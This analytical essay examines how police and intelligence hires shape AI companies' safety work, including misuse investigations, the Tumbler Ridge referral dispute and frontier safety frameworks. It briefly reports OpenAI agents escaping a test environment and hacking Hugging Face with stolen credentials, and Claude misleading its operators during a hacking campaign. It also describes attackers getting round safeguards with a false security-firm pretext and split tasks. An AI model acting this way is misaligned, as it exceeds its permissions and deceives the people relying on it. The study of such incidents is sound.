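Citron and Waldman write in the abstract of their 2026 article that American companies resisted new laws for decades by pointing to their safety teams. If so, even safety work that no statute required was connected to the law, because it helped keep regulation away. They argue that trust and safety is turning into compliance now that regulation has arrived in Europe, and that "paperwork" has replaced collaboration on making services safer.

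In the discussion with Jackson, Waldman explained that a lawyer turns a statute into a memo, a product manager turns the memo into a plan, and an engineer turns the plan into code. The meaning shifts at each step, as in a game of telephone, depending on how each person understands their job. He drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's finding that some in-house lawyers saw themselves as guardians and others as business people. He worries that safety will become the task of a single department, when it used to involve people across the company, including those who designed the products.

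Former officials can still influence how a company meets its legal obligations. A statute that requires a company to "mitigate" a risk does not specify how, and a former prosecutor might respond with more investigations where a designer would change the product. Nobody seems to have compared how the two would respond.

Jackson (2025), reviewing a draft of Citron and Waldman's article in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, was not convinced that compliance was the main problem. He attributed the recent spread of AI spam, fake nudes and violent hate speech to companies that did not seem to care about the consequences. He thought the best work of the previous 15 years had depended on social pressure and the threat of regulation, and that Citron and Waldman had paid too little attention to politics. A political explanation fits Meta's changes of January 2025 better than one based on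 compliance.

In the DSIT interviews, a little over half of the leaders described their function as a single central department, and older functions tended to be more centralised. But 65 per cent said that companies consulted them when a product was still an idea. A central department may therefore still be able to influence design, although leaders who agree to an interview about their own function have some reason to describe it as influential.

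Allen's account of the layoffs comes closest to showing that companies dropped work on harms other than crime. As far as he could tell, most cuts since 2022 had fallen evenly across companies, but Meta had made especially deep cuts to the user researchers who asked people about their bad experiences. He admitted that he had little data. If he is right, Meta gave up a good way to learn about harms that no law defines and no investigator would find. He does not connect the decision to anyone's police background.

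### What would remain without former officials

Most of the emphasis on crime would probably exist even if these companies had never hired a former official. They would still have to report child abuse material, answer warrants and assess the British list of offences. They would also still fight fraud, because it drives away customers. PayPal did so without a prosecutor in charge. Some of this work might be slower or clumsier, because engineers would have to learn what detectives already know about preparing a case.

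Former officials are more likely to affect the work that companies choose to do. American law leaves companies to decide how hard to search for abuse, how many people to assign to foreign propaganda and, in most cases, whether to report a threat to the police when nobody has asked about it. Some politicians now want to make such reports compulsory for threats that users type to chatbots, which would leave less to individual judgement. For now, a few former officials in the right posts could make a real difference to these decisions, though the cases of eBay, Facebook and Twitter give no reliable way to estimate how much.

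Police forces and prosecutors also have some influence on the law, because they lobby for new offences and reporting duties. They may be more persuasive when a company's own staff agree with them. A company that complies with the resulting laws is responding to law enforcement's priorities even if it employs no former officers.

The addition of animal cruelty to Britain's list offers a fairly clean way to separate the influence of the law from that of employees' backgrounds, because few companies are likely to have hired detectives to deal with it. If companies with many former officials and companies with none began looking for such videos only after the change, and put similar effort into it, the law would be the better explanation. If the companies with former officials had started earlier, or did much more than Ofcom required, their employees' backgrounds would explain more.

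## Whom OpenAI and Anthropic hire from policing and intelligence

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both recruited from American intelligence agencies, and OpenAI has also hired from the FBI. Fraudsters and propagandists use the companies' products much as they use social networks, but the companies also own trained AI models that rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. Most of the publicly named former officials either protect the company itself or serve as directors and advisers. The teams that investigate users recruit from a wider range of occupations.

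### Protecting the company

Aristedes Mahairas spent nearly 24 years at the FBI before he became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times article on how he and others came to be in demand. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Constantin gives no numbers for either company.

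In its advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst*, OpenAI says the analyst will look for physical threats to executives, staff and buildings, partly by searching social media. The job includes investigating "persons of interest" and researching "activist" developments that might put employees at risk. A large company has good reasons to do this, but eBay's security staff used a person-of-interest report against two journalists in 2019, so it matters who supervises the analyst.

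Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes three more advertisements. OpenAI wants a senior global security investigator to run cases that may last months and involve employees, suppliers or outside attackers. Applicants need an American security clearance. People usually get one by working for the government or its contractors, so the requirement favours former officials, though the advertisement doesn't mention them. In early 2024 OpenAI asked for three years' experience for an insider risk investigator. Another version of that advertisement, OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator*, raised this to five, and the senior post requires eight.

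Anthropic's insider risk investigator examines security alerts and holds sensitive interviews with employees. The company has also advertised for a threat intelligence engineer, who would track state and criminal hackers who might break into Anthropic, and would search the company's systems for signs of them. At Meta, threat intelligence staff pursue people who abuse the service, so anyone sorting Anthropic's staff by job title could easily count this engineer as a misuse investigator.

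| Advertised job | Main concern | Experience required | Pay before equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, abuse investigator | Users who may be planning violence | 12 years with violent offenders, extremists or high-risk people | $288,000–425,000 |
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator | Insiders, suppliers and outside attackers | 8 years in insider risk, forensics or similar, and a clearance | $230,400–500,000 |
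| OpenAI, protective intelligence analyst | Physical threats to staff and sites | 5 years in protective intelligence or similar | $126,400–225,000 |
| Anthropic, threat intelligence engineer | Hackers who target Anthropic | 5 years in threat intelligence or intrusion analysis | $320,000–405,000 |

OpenAI had security problems well before Mahairas arrived. Some employees had raised concerns internally before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Huxiu recounts that in early 2023 a hacker got into a staff forum and took details of the company's designs. OpenAI told its employees but not the public or the police, because executives did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, then warned the board in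 a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets.

At least some of the demand for counterespionage at OpenAI therefore came from a safety researcher with no police career, long before an FBI veteran ran corporate security. This fits selection better than imprinting. Later events added to the demand. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of planting a recording device in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on what employees can see. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for its jobs under false identities. A company with these problems would want experienced investigators whatever its executives had done earlier in their careers.

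### Counting the recruits

*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports, using workforce data from Revelio Labs, that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

The reports leave some doubt about whether these figures count people or vacancies. Ma writes that Anthropic "has hired 33 employees", which plainly means people. Huxiu uses the Chinese word *zhaopin*, which can mean either hiring or a job opening, and one of its two versions of the figures assigns Anthropic's first nine to 2023. Ma took the numbers from Reuters, which compiled them from Revelio's data. The figures probably count people, but this is too uncertain to rely on heavily, because a company can advertise a job for months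 without filling it.

Even if the figures do count people, they do not show how many recruits are former officials. Revelio grouped the recruits by the work they do, so the 33 at Anthropic could include software engineers who have never worked for a government, and would presumably exclude a former CIA analyst who joined the policy team. Ma's headline, which refers to "former spooks", conflates these recruits with former officials.

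Hiring in these roles more than doubled at both companies in a year. Both were also growing, and the figures do not show whether security staff became a larger share of the workforce. The job site that carried OpenAI's insider risk advertisement lists the company as having 1,001 to 5,000 employees. The 22 recruits of 2026 would therefore be 0.4 to 2.2 per cent of the staff, or less if the site's figure is out of date.

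In a March opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people at most. The two companies hired 55 people for counterintelligence in less than a year. Olson's estimate is rough, but it suggests that the security departments are no longer small compared with the safety teams.

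The security departments did not necessarily take anything from the safety teams. Olson contrasts spending on safety with the far larger sums that go into making AI systems more powerful. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in advertisements for sales ("go-to-market") roles. If alignment research is short of money, spending on model development and sales is a more obvious explanation than spending on corporate security.

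### Directors and advisers

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in 2024. That September, the company said the committee would be able to delay a model's release. No one in corporate security is known to have that power, so Nakasone appears to be the former official with the most influence over OpenAI's priorities. He was, however, one of several members, and the chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. The committee's minutes, which would show whether Nakasone asked about theft and cyberattacks more often than about models that act on their own, are not public.

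Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA; and Roy Blunt, a former senator. Anthropic's executives may well listen to them. But an advisory council does not set budgets or decide on releases, and a company that wants to sell to the American government has commercial reasons to seek advice from people who used to run parts of it.

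Security staff can have little authority even over security. A recruiter of security chiefs, quoted by Huxiu, said these chiefs have no veto and executives do as they please. The AI chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 people for counterintelligence in 2026, by Revelio's count. The same year, it lost its chief executive after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised. It is not known whether any of the 16 warned him.

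### The people who investigate users

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team looks for people who misuse its products. OpenAI's advertisement for an *Abuse Investigator* describes a specialist in violence and terrorism who will follow up leads, "disrupt" abusive operations and handle urgent threats to life, some of them outside working hours. The investigator will also develop signals that help software find similar activity and work with colleagues who write policy.

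The 12 years of experience in OpenAI's advertisement can come from law enforcement, psychology, licensed social work, crisis response, law or special operations. Applicants should also know how to query databases and write code, and should have spent at least two years helping to automate their own work, so a detective who has never used Python would be at a disadvantage against a social worker who has. The advertisement covers only one specialism, and OpenAI might look for different backgrounds in people who investigate scams or propaganda.

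Ben Nimmo, the best-known member of the team, was a journalist and a NATO press officer, not a police officer, before he took up open-source research, which uses publicly available material such as posts and company records. He traced Russian propaganda campaigns for a think tank and then for the research firm Graphika, and led threat intelligence work at Meta before he moved to OpenAI in 2024. He learned to investigate by studying social networks from the outside, though a critic might still count him as a national security hire because of his years at NATO.

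In its advertisement for an abuse investigator, OpenAI asks every applicant, whatever their training, for experience with "threat actors". This makes it hard to attribute the team's outlook to its former police officers, and it may not have many. Because the job is open to people with different training, OpenAI may employ people from policing and social work who handle the same sort of case. It could then test for imprinting by comparing what they recommend, including whether they would warn the police.

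### What a misuse report contains

Both companies publish reports on the abuse they find. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported on a hacking campaign. According to Heath, Anthropic believed that a group backed by the Chinese government had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

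Anthropic's investigators noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent. They banned accounts as they found them and alerted the targets. In 2018, Facebook had waited two weeks before removing a small network of fake pages. The difference is understandable because a hacker already inside a bank can do much more harm in two weeks than fake pages can.

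The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. As with the romance scams, a filter that judged each request alone would probably have let most of them through.

Claude did most of the work in the campaign, but it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that did not work. Anthropic discussed this mainly as an obstacle for the hackers. An alignment researcher would have wanted to know why Claude misled the people instructing it, and whether it does the same to paying customers. The logs used to investigate the hackers could also help answer those questions.

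OpenAI's reports usually contain several cases. The 2024 and 2025 reports typically describe who was behind the accounts, how they behaved, what they used the model to produce, and what effect it had. For propaganda, OpenAI rates the effect on a six-step scale that Nimmo devised before joining the company. The scale is based on how far the material spreads across platforms and communities. This is better than counting removed accounts, because a network of a thousand accounts that nobody reads gets a low score.

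The abuses in these reports resemble the ones Meta describes. They include state propaganda, hacking, scams, and schemes in which North Koreans obtain remote jobs under false names. Companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports do not reliably show how common each abuse is. A case involving a foreign government also attracts more press coverage than one involving a lone user with a stolen credit card.

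### Harm with no account to ban

An investigation of this kind starts with an account whose owner appears to be breaking the rules, and it usually ends with a ban. It does little for someone who has come to depend on a chatbot for companionship, because neither the user nor the company has broken any rule. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It got this figure by measuring conversations in bulk, not by investigating suspects. The estimate also shows that OpenAI could study such a harm while its investigators were pursuing propagandists.

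A clearer example is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. If a customer had done this, OpenAI could have banned them and described the case in its next misuse report, but the intruder was OpenAI's own software. The company brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which published a detailed report in late August.

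Some of an investigator's skills carry over to cases involving AI agents, where someone has to read the logs, establish which credentials the agents used and work out what they accessed. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model working inside a government agency can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that of a disloyal employee, and that insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to this.

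If that argument is right, the people OpenAI and Anthropic hire to watch their employees could add to the work on autonomy risk. They already know how to restrict access to sensitive systems and notice when a trusted insider does something odd. But the companies may not use them this way. In its account of the advertisement, Huxiu reports that Anthropic expects its insider risk investigator to use Claude to speed up investigations, but Huxiu doesn't mention investigating Claude. Assigning the investigator to monitor the company's own AI agents would be good evidence against displacement.

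### The dismissals of October 2026

About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, reporting that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026).

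The three researchers responded with an open letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from anything he shared. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

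On 9 October OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust. Chan notes that it gave no further detail. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a person whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still reveal something the company wanted to keep secret. OpenAI has not disclosed what information was shared or what the rules allowed, both of which an outsider would need to know to assess the dispute.

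Little is known about who investigated the three safety researchers OpenAI fired. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and that they deny it. Huxiu, relying on foreign press reports, adds that an OpenAI team looked through the researchers' own phones and found conversations set to delete themselves. Huxiu calls this the company's *anquan* team, but *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the article also uses the word for the dismissed researchers.

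Corporate security would normally handle a leak investigation, but that is a guess about how companies work and doesn't establish who did what in this case. None of these accounts mentions Mahairas or says that a former police or intelligence officer took part. Free Press Journal places the dismissals after the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging the conference room, but the arrest came on 9 October, eight days after the Journal's story. OpenAI may have known about the device before the arrest, so it could still have affected the mood at the company.

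The dismissals are the closest thing at either company to displacement, because people who worked on monitoring AI systems lost their jobs under rules meant to protect secrets. If their former colleagues now hesitate to speak to METR, research on autonomy risk will suffer no matter who enforced the rules. But in the spring of 2024, before Mahairas joined, OpenAI had already fired Aschenbrenner, the safety researcher who wrote the memo on foreign espionage, for allegedly passing information to outsiders. He said the decision was political.

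## OpenAI and the decision not to call the police before Tumbler Ridge

When OpenAI finds a ChatGPT user who seems dangerous, it also has to decide whether to tell the police, because a banned user can still hurt someone. American law mostly leaves that choice to the company. If police experience changes how people judge a case, the effect should be visible in decisions like this one. In June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a user who had described gun violence. The company banned her but did not call the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

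### From the flag to the lawsuits

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) first made the debate public. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and an automated system flagged her messages. Some of the employees who discussed the messages saw signs of real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. After the ban, she opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only when her name became public.

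On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She killed five students and a staff member at her former school, and then herself. The Next Web (2026) reports 27 injured. According to the Journal, local police had previously visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) confirmed that human reviewers had examined the account and that OpenAI had banned it but had not referred it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

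Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in late April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Futurism reported. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman within days. On 2 September, another 30 people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, filed claims, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed a separate suit on 21 September. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

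### Who made the decision

OpenAI admits that it flagged and banned the account and did not call the police. It disputes the plaintiffs' claims about who decided not to call and why.

The plaintiffs allege that the Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their further claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or somebody under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but do not know first-hand. The province also says that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, and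 cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations played any part. In that statement, he did not say who made the decision or deny that some investigators wanted to make a report.

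The plaintiffs say the whole team made the recommendation, while the Journal attributed it to "some employees". The executives' decision would be easier to defend if the team was split, because they would have been choosing between two professional opinions rather than overriding a unanimous team employed to judge such threats.

The parties also disagree about the ban. The families who sued in April say OpenAI gave the shooter instructions for opening a new account, so "there were no safeguards to evade", as quoted by Futurism. O'Leary had written that OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but conceded that it missed the shooter.

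Few outsiders can judge how alarming the messages were. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### The test for a referral

OpenAI described its policy publicly in August 2025, two months after the ban. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI did not refer users who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that a referral in the June 2025 case would have required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to other people.

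A threat can be credible without being imminent. A user who owns a rifle and spends days writing about shooting people may well intend to do it, but a reviewer looking for the date of a planned attack will not find one.

The newer criteria keep the words "imminent" and "credible" but no longer require the user to spell out a plan. O'Leary explained that a person may pose a risk of violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" with ChatGPT. She wrote that, under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, repeated the change and replaced "may refer" with "we notify law enforcement". Reviewers can now infer from other signs that an attack is close, but OpenAI has not published a list of those signs.

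Mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped to refine the criteria. The April post also mentions civil liberties experts, but OpenAI named none of these people. Police experience therefore informed the policy through advisers who worked alongside people from other fields, and a psychologist who studies violence could easily have recommended the same change. Mental health and behavioural experts also help to assess difficult cases, but OpenAI does not describe a similar continuing role for the law enforcement experts.

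O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the killings that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI did not apply them to this already banned account, which by the company's own assessment now qualified for a referral. A search of earlier bans for violence might have found the account in time.

### From 15 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

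Some OpenAI staff had wanted the company to report more of its other users to the police too. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a later Journal article about a meeting where employees pushed to exceed the 15 to 30 cases the company typically referred each year. The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. This looks like the kind of disagreement between occupations that Abbott's theory would predict, but the occupations here are the employees' current jobs, not their earlier careers.

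On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier number. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of case. *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) adds that it gave no baseline. Still, a difference in definitions would have to be very large to account for most of the increase.

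Violence remains a small part of what OpenAI reports. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The law requires those reports, whereas most reports of threats are voluntary.

### The careers of those who wanted to report

The case would be good evidence for imprinting if the employees who wanted to call the police had mostly been officers or prosecutors and those who disagreed had not. But the Journal does not name any of the dozen or describe their careers. One complaint calls the investigators "trained threat-assessment professionals", which describes their work at OpenAI and could apply to either a former detective or a clinical psychologist. OpenAI recruits investigators from both backgrounds.

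Nothing links Ben Nimmo, the team's best-known investigator, to this decision. Tim Marple, who has criticised OpenAI over the case, worked on the investigations team in 2024, so he may not have taken part in the debate a year later.

This is frustrating, because the debate was close to a proper test. About a dozen people at one company considered the same user at the same time and reached different conclusions. OpenAI could quickly compare their recommendations with their careers. A dozen people are too few to prove much, but the company presumably has records of other disputed cases. The lawsuits may reveal some of this, since American courts can require a defendant to hand over internal messages before trial.

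Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the investigators had earlier been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Critics of police hiring would predict this focus on offenders while the product itself was doing harm, but the priorities could as easily have come from the investigators' previous jobs in trust and safety as from those in the police. The law required the work on child exploitation, and social networks had been pursuing fraud and foreign propaganda for years. Nimmo had led that sort of work at Meta.

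### A screening test applied to 800 million people

A hypothetical calculation shows why a careful company might set a high threshold. The rates in it are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If one in a million of them plans an attack in a given year and talks to ChatGPT about it, that makes 800 people. In this example, software flags 90 per cent of these planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand of all other users. Human reviewers then read what the software has flagged. Under strict criteria, they report 80 per cent of the flagged planners and 1 per cent of the other flagged users. Under looser criteria, they report 95 per cent and 3 per cent.

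| Stage | Planners | Other users | Planners as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | 799,999,200 | 0.0001% |
| After the software | 720 | about 800,000 | 0.09% |
| Reports under strict criteria | 576 | about 8,000 | 6.7% |
| Reports under looser criteria | 684 | about 24,000 | 2.8% |

The software correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless users, but the reviewers' queue still contains more than a thousand of them for every person planning an attack. Under the strict criteria, about one report in 15 concerns a planner, and the police never learn of 224 planners. The looser criteria catch another 108 planners but produce 16,000 more mistaken reports, or 148 for each additional planner.

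These results depend heavily on how rare planners are. If one user in 100,000 were planning an attack, 42 per cent of the reports under the strict criteria would be correct. The example also assumes that a reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless message the software wrongly flagged than any other harmless message. That is optimistic, because the software and the reviewer may both misclassify a gruesome short story as a threat.

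Strict review produces about 8,600 reports a year in this example, ten times OpenAI's recent pace. Nearly all of them are mistakes, so OpenAI's system must dismiss harmless conversations far more often than the imaginary one. That protects privacy, but a system so reluctant to report people will probably miss more planners too. The imaginary reviewers would also have to read about 2,200 flagged accounts a day, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the real team as a "tiny group" that cannot keep up.

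### Privacy and the case for reporting more

A mistaken report may send police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or venting about a former boss. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the distress needless police involvement can cause individuals and families. Little of that harm falls on the company itself. A police force that receives thousands of poor leads also has less time for the good ones.

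Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) suggests that people who fear surveillance may censor themselves, so that those who most need help hide it. A man who stops telling ChatGPT about his violent thoughts may not tell anyone else. How often this happens is hard to measure because the people affected keep their thoughts to themselves.

Civil libertarians also object to the procedure, because the police don't need a warrant when a company volunteers private messages in an emergency. OpenAI's privacy policy lets it disclose conversations on a "good faith belief" that disclosure is necessary. ConductAtlas' *Data Sharing with Law Enforcement and Government Authorities* criticises the discretion this gives the company and notes that users are not guaranteed to be told.

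These were common complaints before the killings. When OpenAI described its policy in August 2025, Futurism reported that the company had "admitted" to scanning conversations and passing threats to the police, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*. Eight months later, Futurism covered OpenAI's failure to alert the police. Both criticisms can be fair, but an executive who read only the first would have had some reason to keep referrals rare.

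A case from Florida is the best reply to the privacy argument. In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. He described waiting for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shooting her if she refused to take him back, according to Huxiu. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed his messages to the local sheriff. Detectives compared them with the texts he had been sending her and arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting. He had remarked in some of the chats that the woman did not know about the threats, and OpenAI's report may have saved her life.

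But the Florida man had named a target, a weapon and a deadline. His case would probably have met the old test, so it supports some reporting but not the looser criteria. The argument for those criteria rests more on Tumbler Ridge and on what local police may already know, which the arithmetic above leaves out. A reviewer in San Francisco sees only the conversation, while local police may have already been to the house and removed guns. Ambiguous messages could mean a great deal to an officer who knows that history. This is a good reason to report some cases that fall short of a clear plan, provided that police treat the report as one piece of information and not as proof.

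No one can say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police had dealt with the shooter before and had removed the guns only temporarily. A report might have led them to act differently, or just to visit once more.

OpenAI can also reduce the danger without telling anyone about a user. In October, it announced that it would give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks and that it planned to end chats in which someone fixates on violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that under-18s will lose access to practical information about weapons. These measures resemble situational crime prevention because they make an attack harder to plan even if nobody has identified the planner. However, they do not warn intended victims, so they cannot fully replace referrals.

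### Whether the law should require reports

Marple, the former investigator, argues that governments should require AI companies to report violent threats. He complained to Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except people who profit from them. Such a legal duty would have made it harder for executives, whatever their reasons, to overrule the staff who wanted to report in June 2025.

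Supporters can point to the Tarasoff case of 1976, in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens another person may have to take steps to protect the intended victim. American law permits AI companies to disclose messages in an emergency but does not require them to, as Huxiu explains. The comparison with therapists is useful up to a point, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask what he meant, while OpenAI's reviewers have a transcript written by a stranger, one of the product's 800 million users.

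The main difficulty with a duty to report is that it would increase the number of false reports. If a company faces a fine for staying silent and no penalty for a mistaken report, its lawyers will advise it to report nearly everything. The duty to report child abuse material works better because companies have lists of known images, and no such list exists for threats. A duty limited to users who name a target and a time would produce fewer mistakes but might well have missed the Tumbler Ridge account. In the United States, a law that also forced companies to search conversations would probably face a constitutional challenge, on the ground that the companies were searching on the government's behalf.

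Requiring companies to explain their decisions seems easier to defend than requiring them to report users to the police. An outside auditor could read a sample of flagged conversations, including those the company chose not to refer to the police, and publish how often it agreed with the company's decisions. This would expose an executive who overruled investigators to protect the company's image, without sending the police thousands of extra names. It would do less for victims whose cases fell outside the sample.

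### What changed the policy

Executives made the final decision not to call the police in June 2025, according to both the Journal's report and the lawsuits. The lawsuits differ from OpenAI's account mainly on which executives were involved and what their motives were. The employees who disagreed with the decision, whatever their backgrounds, lacked the authority to act on their own judgement.

Those backgrounds also do little to explain why the company went from a few dozen referrals a year to over 200 in three months. Nobody has reported that large numbers of former police officers joined the team in between. A change in the staff could have contributed, but the pressure on OpenAI is much better documented. O'Leary told the minister that their meeting had "underscored that Canadians expect continued concrete action". In the United States, the Office of Rep. Foushee published a letter that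 cited Tumbler Ridge and urged AI companies to act immediately. By September, courts had more than 30 other lawsuits over harm to chatbot users, and Florida's attorney general was criminally investigating OpenAI over a different shooting.

Public outrage and the threat of liability therefore probably explain most of the increase. They do not fully explain the new criteria, if O'Leary is right that work on them began months before the killings. The outside experts and the employees who had argued for more reports may deserve some of the credit for that early work. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. If it includes quarterly referrals since the start of 2025, it will show whether they began to rise that autumn, when the company says it was already rethinking its criteria, or only after February 2026.

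## What AI companies' safety frameworks cover

OpenAI's rules on calling the police cover users who might kill one person or a dozen. AI companies address harm on a much larger scale in separate documents called frontier safety frameworks. In these, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, eight of which set conditions for halting development.

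The risks listed in the frameworks provide a rough test of whether crime-fighting has pushed out work on autonomy risk and structural risk. If it has, nearly all of them should be things that a terrorist, a criminal or a hostile state could do with a model. The test is only rough because a company can list a danger that hardly anyone on its staff studies.

### Eleven dangers

The main lists in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) together contain eleven dangers. The right-hand column sorts them by who or what would cause the harm. "Misaligned" AI is AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

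| Company | Danger on the main list | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Misuse |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks | Mostly misuse |
| OpenAI | AI that speeds up its own improvement | Mostly autonomy |
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Misuse |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Misuse |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Autonomy |
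| Anthropic | Automated research in key fields | Misuse, autonomy and structural |
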